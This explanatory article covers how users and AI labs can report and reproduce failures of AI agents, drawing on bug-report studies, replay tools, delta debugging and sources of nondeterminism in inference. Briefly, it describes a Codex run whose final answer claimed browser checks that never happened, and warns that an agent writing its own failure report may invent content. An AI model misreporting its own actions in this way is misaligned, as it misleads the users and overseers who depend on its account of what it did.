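# What a User's Report Must Contain for an AI Lab to Reproduce an Agent's Failure

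## What does it mean to reproduce an agent's failure?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. To reproduce one of its failures, a lab must find its own record of the run, restore the conditions the run started from, and recognise the failure when it recurs. A useful report from the user enables the lab to do all three.

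A run here means one complete attempt at a task, with every model output, action and result in order. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, point out that an agent's failure is usually a chain of model calls, actions and branching decisions rather than a single wrong output. A new run rarely produces the same chain, so "reproduce" needs a more careful definition than it does for ordinary software.

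### The agent loop, and where unrecorded things enter

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses a small task to describe the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts and carries out its actions.

1. The user types a request: "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md". What the user pictures (which components, how much detail) stays in the user's head.

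2. The harness builds the context, meaning the exact text the model receives at a given step. Codex puts a good deal ahead of those seven words: base instructions for the particular model, definitions of the available tools, a message about file permissions and network access, any standing instructions it gathers from the user's setup, and a note of the working directory and shell. OpenAI's server contributes a system message whose content the server alone controls. A user who copies out the visible conversation captures almost none of this.

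3. The model produces output. In the example this is some reasoning and a tool call, which is a request that the harness run something, here a command that prints the README file. The reasoning reaches the user's machine as a short summary plus an encrypted block for the server to decrypt. Nothing on the screen shows which hardware served the request.

4. The harness runs the tool call. Whatever the README contains at that moment now enters the run, and so does the state of anything else a tool touches, such as a database or a web page. Users can also attach tools from outside servers, and those servers can change the list of tools they offer in the middle of a conversation.

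5. The harness appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The record now holds what the tool returned, but not necessarily why. If the tool consulted a clock or a database on the way, a log of its inputs and outputs leaves that out.

6. The loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. On a long task the harness may by then have replaced the earlier conversation with a summary (compaction), so the last context no longer contains what the first one did. The main result, the edited file, sits on the user's disk and not in the closing message.

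In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram "is missing the bike shed", although nobody had mentioned one. This is a programmer's joke, but it also fairly represents one kind of failure report, in which the user's disappointment is real and its source lies in the first step, which no log records.

### Replay, recurrence and confirmed cause

An engineer who has "reproduced" a failure may have done any of three things.

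One way to reproduce a failure is replay, which means re-executing the run with the recorded model outputs and tool results. Chronicle, a tool built by Chawla and Koul, saves the input and output of each model call, tool call and branching decision, and can feed them back without calling the model. In one of their six test incidents, a trading agent mistakes a dollar amount for a number of shares. Asked to sell about $1,000 of stock, it sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chawla and Koul replayed all six incidents 20 times and found no divergence, so the same sale recurred every time. They simulated the model, so this result is evidence only about the replay machinery. Replay lets engineers examine what happened as often as they like and test the ordinary code around the model without paying for model calls. It doesn't show how likely the sale was in the first place.

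Even a replay can match the original run on one measure but not another. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents. They counted a run as reproduced if the printed output, database changes and test verdict all matched. Using the original runs' declared settings, they reproduced 42 of the 71 runs. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, they reproduced 68.

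Most of that gap was cosmetic. In 25 runs the first mismatch was a line of text about when a login token expires, and when printed text was left out of the comparison, the counts were 66 and 70. A live agent might still have reacted to the different text. More troubling were four runs whose printed output and verdict matched the original while the phone app's database held different rows. A lab that checked only the output and verdict would have called these perfect reproductions, so a claim to have replayed a failure means little unless the lab says what matched.

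Recurrence, by contrast, means that the same kind of failure appears again when the lab starts the task afresh, with the model and tools responding live, at a rate the lab can measure. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restarted 536 failed runs, in which several language-model agents shared a web task, three times each. The original failure came back in 68% of the restarts, but in all three restarts for only 41% of the cases. When the researchers supplied the recorded steps up to the point of failure and let the run continue live, the figures rose to 81% and 52%.

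From a recurrence rate, a lab can learn whether the problem still exists and how common it is, and get a baseline for judging a fix. To measure the rate, someone has to decide what counts as the same failure. In one case, Wikipedia's servers answered normally during the original run but refused the repeat with a "too many requests" error. Luan and colleagues did not count failures that differed in this way as reproductions, even when both fell into the same broad category. A lab working from a user's report has to make the same decision, and it can't if the user wrote only "it didn't work."

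A cause is confirmed when changing one factor, with the rest held fixed, makes the failure appear or disappear. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, describes an example. Anthropic had added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100. After users complained about quality, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Engineers can learn what to change from this kind of finding, but not from a replay or a recurrence rate.

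There may be more than one such factor. In the trading incident, adding a cap on order size to the tool blocks the sale even though the model's recorded mistake is unchanged, so the missing cap is a confirmed cause. The misread figure is presumably a cause too, since a correct figure would also have prevented the sale.

None of these results implies the others. The recorded trade would replay perfectly even if the live model never made that mistake again. A failure that recurs two times in three may have many explanations. Anthropic measured the effect of its word limits on evaluation tasks, which does not show that the limits made any particular user's session worse.

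If a task passes when restarted after a fix, that doesn't show the fix worked, though assuming so is probably the most tempting error. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each under the same configuration, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. Restarting without a fix also "repaired" 6.9% of the 536 failures within three tries. In one of these cases, the task was to find how often it snows in Chicago on New Year's Eve. The web pages the agent opened didn't provide the data, but the restarted run still gave the accepted answer of 30%, while acknowledging that it was based on general historical patterns.

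Even after reading the record carefully, a lab still needs to re-run the agent. *VERSE*, a 2026 paper on automatically improving agent harnesses, tested diagnoses by re-executing recorded runs. It found that a language model reading a record identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where it happened.

### Where a failure can sit

A lab looking for a cause has at least six places to look.

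The model may produce bad output from a good context. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex run whose final answer listed browser checks that never took place. The harness had no record of the tool calls, and the user had never granted access to the tools.

The harness may mishandle good output. In another of their cases, the model wrote a valid description of a code change, which contained backticks. The harness passed the description through the command shell, which treated the words inside the backticks as a command and dropped them.

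Both depend on the serving infrastructure, the servers and software that run the model, which can also fail. InfoQ (2025) reported on three overlapping faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025, one of which affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. OpenAI's Codex team found a smaller fault that autumn. A bug in how the system selected output tokens made some answers switch language mid-sentence, in under 0.25% of sessions (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

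The remaining places are a tool, the environment (the files, accounts and web pages that a run reads or changes) and the request itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up order histories and falls back on generic advice whenever the lookup service limits its requests. The paper also explains that a request for "a concise summary" leaves more room for interpretation than a request for a three-sentence summary. It treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes, so a failure may well involve more than one of these places.

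When a user reports that "it forgot what it had done", the harness may well be the cause, because it has produced this symptom in at least two documented ways. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, and users described the agent as forgetful and repetitive. In a Codex case from Chen and colleagues' collection, compaction produced a summary that omitted the files the agent had already edited. The agent made a new plan and waited for the user, with no crash or warning.

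But the same words fit other explanations:

- The model may have the full history in its context and still overlook part of it. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding assistant that misses an existing piece of a codebase and plans a duplicate. If the assistant had written that piece itself an hour earlier, the user would call it forgetting.
- A server fault that degrades one response in the middle of a long task could look much the same.
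- Tibo describes runs in which Codex's file-editing tool rejected a change and the model resorted to deleting the file and creating it again. An interruption between those two actions leaves the user with no file, and finished work seems to have vanished.
- A colleague may have switched the project to another branch, in which case the agent repeats the work because the files on disk no longer contain it.
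- The user may have opened a new conversation and typed "carry on". Codex includes the earlier history only when the message goes to the existing conversation.

One model behaviour can also cause several symptoms. Chen and colleagues studied 255 bug reports from four agent projects in which the failure depended on both the model's output and how the harness handled it. When the model passed an unexpected value to a tool, 11 of 12 cases in the LangChain framework ended in a crash. In Google's Gemini-CLI, the most common result was a loop of failed retries, which occurred in 13 of 29 cases.

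Users and developers also don't agree on where the fault lies. Users pointed to the harness in 168 of the 255 reports, either by complaining about it or by submitting a code change. Developers explicitly blamed the model in 39, and in 116 they took part without settling on where a fix belonged. The largest group of failures, 108, were silent errors, meaning wrong results presented as correct. A user can hardly diagnose those from the final message. An exact account of which work went missing, and when, is more useful to a lab than the user's guess about what was at fault.

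### Who holds the evidence

Only the user knows what the request was supposed to achieve. Ezell and colleagues note that users may also have details that the lab lacks, such as which accounts and permissions they gave the agent and which software libraries are on their machine. The user usually has the files from before and after the run too, at least until the next edit.

An employer may hold more data than its staff realise. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code explains how administrators can export usage data for all their users, in a stream separate from the operational data that goes to Anthropic. Anthropic says the equivalent stream for Cowork, another of its agent products, includes whether the user approved or rejected each action or existing permissions allowed it, which model handled each request, and any errors returned. A shared identifier links everything that followed from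 one prompt.

The tool provider holds the server's record of each tool call. When Wikipedia refused the repeated request in Luan and colleagues' experiment, the researchers could see the error code, but only Wikipedia's logs could show what the server had counted and why it refused.

The lab holds the server's system message, the hidden reasoning, the history of recent changes and a record of which machine did the work, but it may still be unable to match any of this to a complaint. Tibo's team could trace problem conversations to the exact hardware only after it had rebuilt the command users run to submit feedback. Privacy rules are another obstacle. Anthropic explained in its September 2025 postmortem, quoted by Willison (2025), that its internal controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback.

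Sometimes the lab has no record of the failed run. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic's default storage period in 2025 was 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. Bolin explains that for Codex users who opt out, OpenAI keeps the decryption key for the model's reasoning but not the data. The lab can then read the reasoning only if the customer saved the encrypted text and provides it.

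## What makes a ordinary software bug report useful?

Developers had trouble getting evidence from users long before agents existed, and researchers have measured which parts of a bug report help. Much of what they found also applies to agents, but the findings that depend on a program doing the same thing every time need changing.

### What developers need and what users can supply

In the best-known study, *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2008), Bettenburg, Just and colleagues surveyed developers and users from three open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. They invited 872 developers, each with at least 50 assigned bugs, and 1,354 users who had each filed at least 25 reports. They received 156 responses from developers and 310 from users, and kept 130 and 215 after discarding inconsistent ones.

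Both groups saw the same list of 16 items. Developers ticked the items they had used when fixing bugs, then chose up to three that had helped most. Users ticked the items they had provided, then chose up to three that were hardest to provide. The percentages below show how many of the people who ticked an item also put it in their top three.

| Part of the report | What a developer can do with it | Helped developers most | Hardest for users |
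|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | Repeat the user's actions and watch the failure happen | 83% | 51% |
| Stack trace (the chain of functions running at the moment of a crash) | Go straight to the code that broke | 57% | 24% |
| Test case (a small input or program that triggers the failure) | Trigger the failure on demand and check a fix | 51% | 75% |
| Actual result | Recognise the failure when it recurs | 33% | 2% |
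| Expected result | Decide whether there is a bug at all | 22% | 3% |
| Version | Run the same code as the user | 12% | 1% |
| Operating system | Match the user's surroundings | 4% | 1% |

The items developers had used most often were steps to reproduce, actual and expected results, stack traces and test cases.

Users largely knew which items developers valued. Their guessed ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the developers' own, where 1 would be the same order. But what users provided had almost no correlation with what developers valued (−0.035). Better instructions alone would therefore not have closed the gap, and Bettenburg and colleagues recommended tools that collect the evidence, including ones that record a user's actions for later replay. These users were experienced reporters, and someone who has never filed a bug report would presumably find it harder to provide what developers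 need.

The three most valued items in a bug report work differently for an agent. Steps to reproduce restore the starting point but no longer guarantee the same outcome, so it helps if the user says how many times they tried and how often the agent failed. A test case needs the starting files, the exact request and a check that detects the failure. An error that doesn't cause a crash leaves no stack trace.

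The nearest substitute for a stack trace is probably the tool-call log. Chen and colleagues advise users to say first what kind of symptom they saw (a silent error, a crash, an error in the output, a retry loop or a hang), then collect the model output, tool arguments, context state or tool-call log that exposed it. Users often can't see much of this, so the mismatch from 2008 remains and may well be worse.

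The expected result matters more in a report about an agent than in one about ordinary software. Developers rated it low, perhaps because a crash or a dead button is plainly wrong whatever the user had in mind. But whether an agent's summary is too long, or its diagram needs a bike shed, is a matter of judgement, and only the user can say what they wanted. The expected result is also one of the easiest things to write down, yet people often leave it out. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Among reports with no known AI involvement, 43% lacked an adequate statement of expected behaviour and 38% lacked adequate steps to reproduce.

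### A complete report can still be wrong

Bettenburg and colleagues also asked developers which problems in reports had delayed them most. Developers cited errors in the steps to reproduce most often (79%), slightly ahead of incomplete information (74%), followed by a wrong account of what happened (48%) and errors in test cases (38%).

Duplicate reports scored only 10%. In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, the journal version of the study, Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues (2010) found that duplicates often add evidence. In Eclipse, they added an average of 0.9 stack traces per original report. An agent failure that others have already described is still worth reporting, because a lab can compare the versions and settings involved.

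The 2008 paper introduced a prototype called CUEZILLA, which scored a report and suggested additions, such as a screenshot. Developers had rated 289 real reports from 1 to 5, and CUEZILLA learned to predict those ratings from features that software can detect: lists, keywords, code samples, stack traces, patches, screenshots and readability. It matched the developers' rating for 31–48% of reports, depending on the project. The 2010 version sorted reports into three groups of roughly equal size. Its best models were right 43–50% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing.

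That result is modest because CUEZILLA largely measured whether a report looked like a good one. Readability scores and itemised lists were among the strongest predictors in all three projects, and the tool could not detect whether the steps to reproduce a bug were wrong.

This weakness matters more now that language models are very good at producing reports that look right. Liu and colleagues compared reports within the same project and quarter. Those with AI involvement were more complete, but maintainers were not significantly more likely to confirm the bug. The odds of confirmation were 2.25 times as high when people had used AI to reproduce the bug, but using it to write the report made no significant difference. Maintainers rejected 24% of AI-generated reproducers (the scripts or steps meant to trigger a bug), compared with 5% of others.

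If a user asks an agent to report its own failure, the agent will probably fill in every heading, but it may invent some of the content, like the browser checks in the Codex case that never took place. The user should at least separate what they saw from what the agent added.

Models may be more useful for testing reports than for polishing them. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) proposes a system in which agents improve a report and then repeatedly try to reproduce the bug. Those attempts would at least check whether the steps work.

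Newer evidence mostly supports the old ranking. In Liu and colleagues' data, the odds of confirmation were 17% lower when a report lacked steps to reproduce and 20% lower when it lacked the expected behaviour. The largest drop, 33%, was for reports that didn't identify the affected component, which developers in 2008 had rated at just 3%. These are associations, and people who can name the component may simply understand the software better. Users of agents will struggle to name it, because a fault in the model and a fault in the harness can look identical from outside.

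The ranking changes more when an agent reads the report. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, took 65 reports that contained every kind of information, deleted one kind at a time and had an agent attempt the repair. Deleting both the steps to reproduce and the expected behaviour made no significant difference. Deleting suggested fixes lowered the odds of a correct repair by 35%, and deleting clues about the bug's location as well lowered them by 58%.

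This is weak evidence for leaving the steps out of a report about an agent's failure. Bruno and colleagues gave the repair agent the exact code from before the fix, but a lab may not have the files the failed run started from. A user who suggests a fix for an agent is also probably guessing.

### Why developers fail to reproduce bugs

In Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah (2014), in *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports*, the evidence comes from 188,319 reports on five open-source projects and one company's products. Developers had marked 17% of them as non-reproducible at some point. The researchers read 1,643 of these and sorted them by cause:

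- In 45%, the bug had already gone, usually because a fix for a related bug had removed it.
- In 24%, the user's environment differed from the developer's. One Firefox user's problem disappeared after they reinstalled their extensions.
- In 14%, the report contained too little information.
- In 12%, the user and the developer expected different things, and the software was working as designed.
- In 3%, the failure was intermittent.
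- The remaining 2% had other causes, such as a user's mistake.

The company supplied 643 of the 1,643 reports, so the shares may not hold elsewhere. A bug can be harmful even if developers can't reproduce it. The paper mentions a Facebook flaw that let anyone post on other people's walls. Facebook's engineers had dismissed the original report because it lacked technical detail.

Intermittent failures are a 3% remainder in ordinary software but the normal case for agents. This also makes the largest category harder to recognise. If an ordinary program stops failing after an update, the bug has probably gone, but one successful restart of an agent is much weaker evidence. The date and version of the failed run let the lab check whether any relevant change has shipped since.

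The 24% share for environments seems to conflict with the low scores for version and operating system in the 2008 survey. Liu and colleagues also found no significant link between missing environment details and whether maintainers confirmed a bug. A likely explanation is that these details are decisive for only a minority of bugs and irrelevant to the rest. Users can't tell in advance whether their bug is one of that minority, which is a good reason for the product to record the environment automatically.

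### Letting the software send the report

Microsoft took this approach with Windows Error Reporting, which it began in 1999. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, the company's account of the system's first ten years, describes how it works. When a program crashes, software on the user's computer builds a label from the program's name, the module that failed and where in its code the failure occurred, then sends it to Microsoft if the user consents. The server groups reports with the same likely cause into one "bucket" and counts them.

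Most reports contain only this label. If programmers need more, the system requests a small extract of memory and the computer's configuration the next time the crash occurs, and after that, full memory dumps or related files. It notifies programmers only when a bucket contains enough reports.

Microsoft found that its programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug reported by this system as one reported by a person. The paper attributes this to automatic reports capturing the program's internal state, while people describe symptoms. Some of the difference may come from the threshold, which filters out bugs that few people encounter.

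Many reports together can also reveal a cause that no single report would. In one group of crashes, 96% of the computers were running the same third-party device driver, which was far less common among computers in general. Microsoft contacted the vendor, who found a bug that corrupted memory.

The system can mistakenly split one bug's reports across several buckets or group unrelated bugs together. In a preview of Office 2010, splitting may have misplaced as many as 37% of reports. Among Windows kernel crashes in 2008, the system put up to 14% into buckets with unrelated bugs. Microsoft (2020) calls such splitting "bucket spray" and explains that it can happen when a bucket's label includes something that changes, such as a timestamp. A problem that occurs tens of thousands of times a day then produces tens of thousands of buckets with one report each, and none is large enough to trigger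 an automatic bug report.

An agent's harness can use the same method for crashes, hangs and failed tool calls. A silent error doesn't trigger a report, so the lab depends on the user to complain. These complaints are also hard to group. A model words its output differently each time, so labels based on its wording would scatter reports of the same bug across many groups, while a label like "wrong answer" would combine unrelated failures. Stable details such as the tool, the error code and the harness version are probably a better basis for grouping.

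Asking for more data later is also riskier with an agent. Microsoft could wait for the next crash because the same bug would produce similar evidence on another machine. An agent may take different steps the next time it fails, and the first user's files may have changed by then. Users should save a copy of the files right away, even if they don't send it.

### Reducing a failure to its smallest form

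A report that reproduces the failure may still contain much irrelevant material. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) describes delta debugging, a method that removes this material automatically. It needs an input that fails and an automatic test that returns "pass", "fail" or "unresolved". The method splits the input into parts and tests each one alone, then tests the input with each part removed. Whenever a smaller version still fails, the method continues from that version. If none does, it splits the input more finely.

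Suppose an input has eight lines, and the program fails only when lines 1, 7 and 8 are all present.

1. Neither half (lines 1–4 or 5–8) fails, so the method divides the input into four pairs.
2. No pair fails alone. With lines 3 and 4 removed, the program still fails, so those lines go.
3. It also fails with lines 5 and 6 removed, which leaves 1, 2, 7 and 8.
4. No single line fails alone, but the program fails without line 2, so that goes too.
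5. Removing any one of the remaining lines stops the failure, so the method ends with 1, 7 and 8.

This takes 19 different tests. The method doesn't try every combination, so the result is minimal only in the sense that no single line can be removed.

Hildebrandt and Zeller used delta debugging on a crash in the Mozilla browser that followed 95 recorded user actions. It reduced the actions to three, which Zeller lists in slides on the work: pressing P while holding Alt, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. It also cut the web page being printed from 896 lines to one. The whole process took 139 test runs and 35 minutes.

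In principle, a lab could narrow down an agent's failure in the same way by removing files, earlier messages, standing instructions or tools. But the method relies on each test being reliable. If an agent fails two times in three, then each time the lab removes something irrelevant, there is a one in three chance that the next run succeeds anyway and the method wrongly keeps the irrelevant part. Running each test three times, and counting it as a failure if any run fails, lowers that chance to 1 in 27.

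With more runs, the lab is also more likely to make the opposite mistake, in which it removes the real cause but still sees a failure because the agent has gone wrong in some other way. To avoid this, the lab has to test for the particular failure that the user reported, so it needs a precise account of the actual result. Repetition also takes time. At three runs per test, the Mozilla reduction would have needed 417 runs. Those tests took about 15 seconds each, but an agent's task can take hours.

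## Why can the same request lead to a different run?

An agent may succeed in the lab where it failed for the user, even if the lab has the user's exact request, the same starting files and the same version of the agent. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software chooses each word partly at random. The rest comes from how servers do arithmetic when many people are using them at once.

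### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, a step called sampling. The chosen token becomes part of the context for the next token.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. The software divides each score by the temperature T, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the more likely token's probability rises to 69%, and at 2 it falls to 55%. At zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token every time.

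The random draws come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. But in practice, neither a fixed seed nor a temperature of zero guarantees identical output.

### Why output varies at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, and does the same for each remaining 4, so the total is 1,000. If it first adds 1,000 + 4 and 4 + 4 separately, it gets 1,000 and 8, which make 1,008 and round to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012. Real chips keep more digits, but a model needs an enormous number of additions for every token.

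*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum of four numbers to explain why the order of addition changes from one request to the next. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch because this is much faster. If a batch contains only one request, the software may split its sum between two processors so that neither sits idle, but with four requests it can give each processor whole sums. The order in which the chip adds the same four numbers therefore depends on how many other requests share the batch.

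*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that the same request gets different outputs mainly because the server's load changes, not because thousands of processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, as people often assume. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave exactly the same result every time. A server that received the same set of requests would also produce the same outputs, but each user controls only their own request, and the load from other users changes constantly.

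Factors besides batch size can also change a model's output. Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network, and *DiFR* (2025) explains that which part is used can depend on the other requests in the batch. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) cites earlier work in which outputs at temperature zero also varied with the type of GPU and the number of GPUs sharing the model.

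Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is ahead, and the model then bases everything it writes afterwards on different text.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

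All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The larger group must have split many more times after that.

The researchers then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, with "batch-invariant" ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. Changing only the kernels removed the variation, so batch size is a confirmed cause in this setup. The experiment covered only one model and one prompt, so we can't infer much from the figure of 80 about how much other requests would vary.

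The fix slows generation. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version.

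The slowdown can be much greater on large models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut a server's output of tokens per second by up to 74%. Their own system processes each prompt alone, then pads every later batch to a fixed size, which keeps the order of additions constant while using mostly ordinary kernels. It produced 15–324% more output per second than the batch-invariant approach. Its guarantee applies only when the hardware, software and division of work between GPUs stay the same.

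### What control is available in late 2026?

People who run open-weight models on their own servers can get repeatable output if they accept slower generation. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature that one setting turns on. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, which is off by default. Both features also work at temperatures above zero, where a fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable.

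Customers of the commercial labs have less control. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before answering, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support "none", so developers can't set a temperature for them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave out temperature and the related sampling settings.

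Seeds are hardly more useful. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that the Chat Completions interface accepts a seed and gives "(mostly) deterministic" results. The response includes a "system fingerprint", which changes when OpenAI alters its configuration. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match.

In the forum post *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer points out that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated and that the newer Responses interface doesn't have one. GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through the Responses interface, so an agent built on it apparently has no seed to record.

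Even full control at the lab wouldn't recreate the user's run, because the original batch is gone. A deterministic re-run might always produce "Queens" when the user was one of the eight who got "New York City". Repeating it 100 times would give the same answer 100 times, so the lab couldn't learn how often the failure occurs.

Deterministic inference is more useful when a lab tries many different seeds. If seed 37 produces the failure and the tools respond the same way each time, engineers can reproduce it at will. But if they change the prompt to test a possible cause, the model's output probabilities change too, and the same random draws can produce a different output, so they still have to compare failure rates across many runs. Replaying recorded outputs avoids this variation, but only because it doesn't call the model.

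### How small differences grow in an agent

In an agent, each difference can change the actions that follow, whereas it hardly matters whether a chatbot says "Queens" or "New York City". As an invented example, suppose a run contains 200 independent decisions, each with a 0.99 probability of coming out the same way on a repeat. The chance that all 200 repeat is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If each probability were 0.999, the chance would be about 82%. This is why a long run rarely repeats exactly, though many of the differences do no harm.

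Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation in real coding agents. They used 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software projects and automated tests check the results. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, one of which was zero. Each of the 12 combinations attempted every task ten times, for 60,000 runs.

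Across ten attempts, the gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero didn't eliminate this variation. In one such combination, the model Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks.

The results for individual tasks matter more to someone trying to reproduce a single failure. With one of the harnesses, a model called DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it both succeeded and failed on 37.4% of tasks. A user and a lab could easily get opposite results on any of those tasks without either making a mistake.

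Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview with the other harness, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. Setting the temperature to zero therefore delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it. It also lowered the agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. A lab that sets the temperature to zero to get a steadier test may therefore measure a failure rate that doesn't apply to the agent users ran.

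In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to this early difference. That is plausible, but two runs can't establish it, since they would probably have diverged again anyway. To test the claim, someone would have to continue many runs from each opening and compare how often they failed.

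Both harnesses kept the full conversation, so the study also leaves out any variation that compaction adds. Two slightly different summaries could presumably lead an agent to take different actions.

Tools can add variation of their own. Yagubyan (2026) removed this variation in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* by building ten simulated tools, such as a calendar and an email search, that always returned the same output for the same input. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 1,140 runs.

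Yagubyan compared pairs of runs of the same task, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. The order in which the agent used tools scored 0.87 on average, and the arguments (the details the model passes to a tool, such as a date or a search phrase) scored 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. A lab checking whether a failure has recurred should therefore compare what the agent did, since the wording of the answer will almost always differ.

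Vague requests made the agents less consistent. For tasks like "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the score for arguments was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. Users therefore have good reason to quote their request exactly, since a lab that works from a tidied-up paraphrase may be testing an easier task.

Yagubyan also found that when two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps in 60% of cases. This finding needs more caution because the tasks needed only about two or three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps in which to diverge.

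The study also found that agents succeeded less often when their choice of tools was inconsistent (61% for the less consistent half, compared with 90% for the other), but not when the arguments they passed to those tools were inconsistent. Harder tasks may explain part of the link between tool choice and success. The finding about arguments may not hold for tools where a mistake does more harm than it would in a search. In the trading incident described earlier, for example, the agent chose the right tool but passed it the wrong number of shares.

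### How many runs does a lab need?

If an agent fails with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Failure rate per run | Chance of at least one failure in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 30% | 97% | 9 |
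| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 149 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

If an agent fails a task 2% of the time, an engineer who runs the task ten times and sees no failure has learned very little. Even after 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate p could reasonably be as high as just under 3%, the solution to (1 − p)^100 = 0.05. A 3% failure rate is serious in a product that runs millions of tasks.

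The same arithmetic applies to testing a fix. If a failure occurred in 30% of runs before the fix, ten clean runs afterwards are fairly strong evidence that something has changed. If it occurred in 2% of runs, there is a 13% chance of 100 clean runs even if the fix did nothing.

Detecting a small change in an overall benchmark score also takes repeated runs. Assuming the variation typical of their data, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a lab needs about nine full benchmark runs of each agent version to detect a difference of two percentage points, and 36 to detect a difference of one.

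A lab would like to know the failure rate before it tries to reproduce a failure, but it can learn from a single report only that the rate isn't zero. Suppose a million people run similar tasks, and one run in 10,000 fails. About a hundred people will see a failure, and each of them could send the same report as someone whose task fails every time. People who had no trouble don't write in, so the lab can't tell from the report how many runs succeeded.

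The lab also can't safely use the average recurrence rate of other failures to predict how often this one will recur. If every failure in Luan and colleagues' restarts had recurred at the average rate of 68%, about 31% would have come back all three times (0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68). In fact, 41% did, which suggests that some failures recur much more reliably than others.

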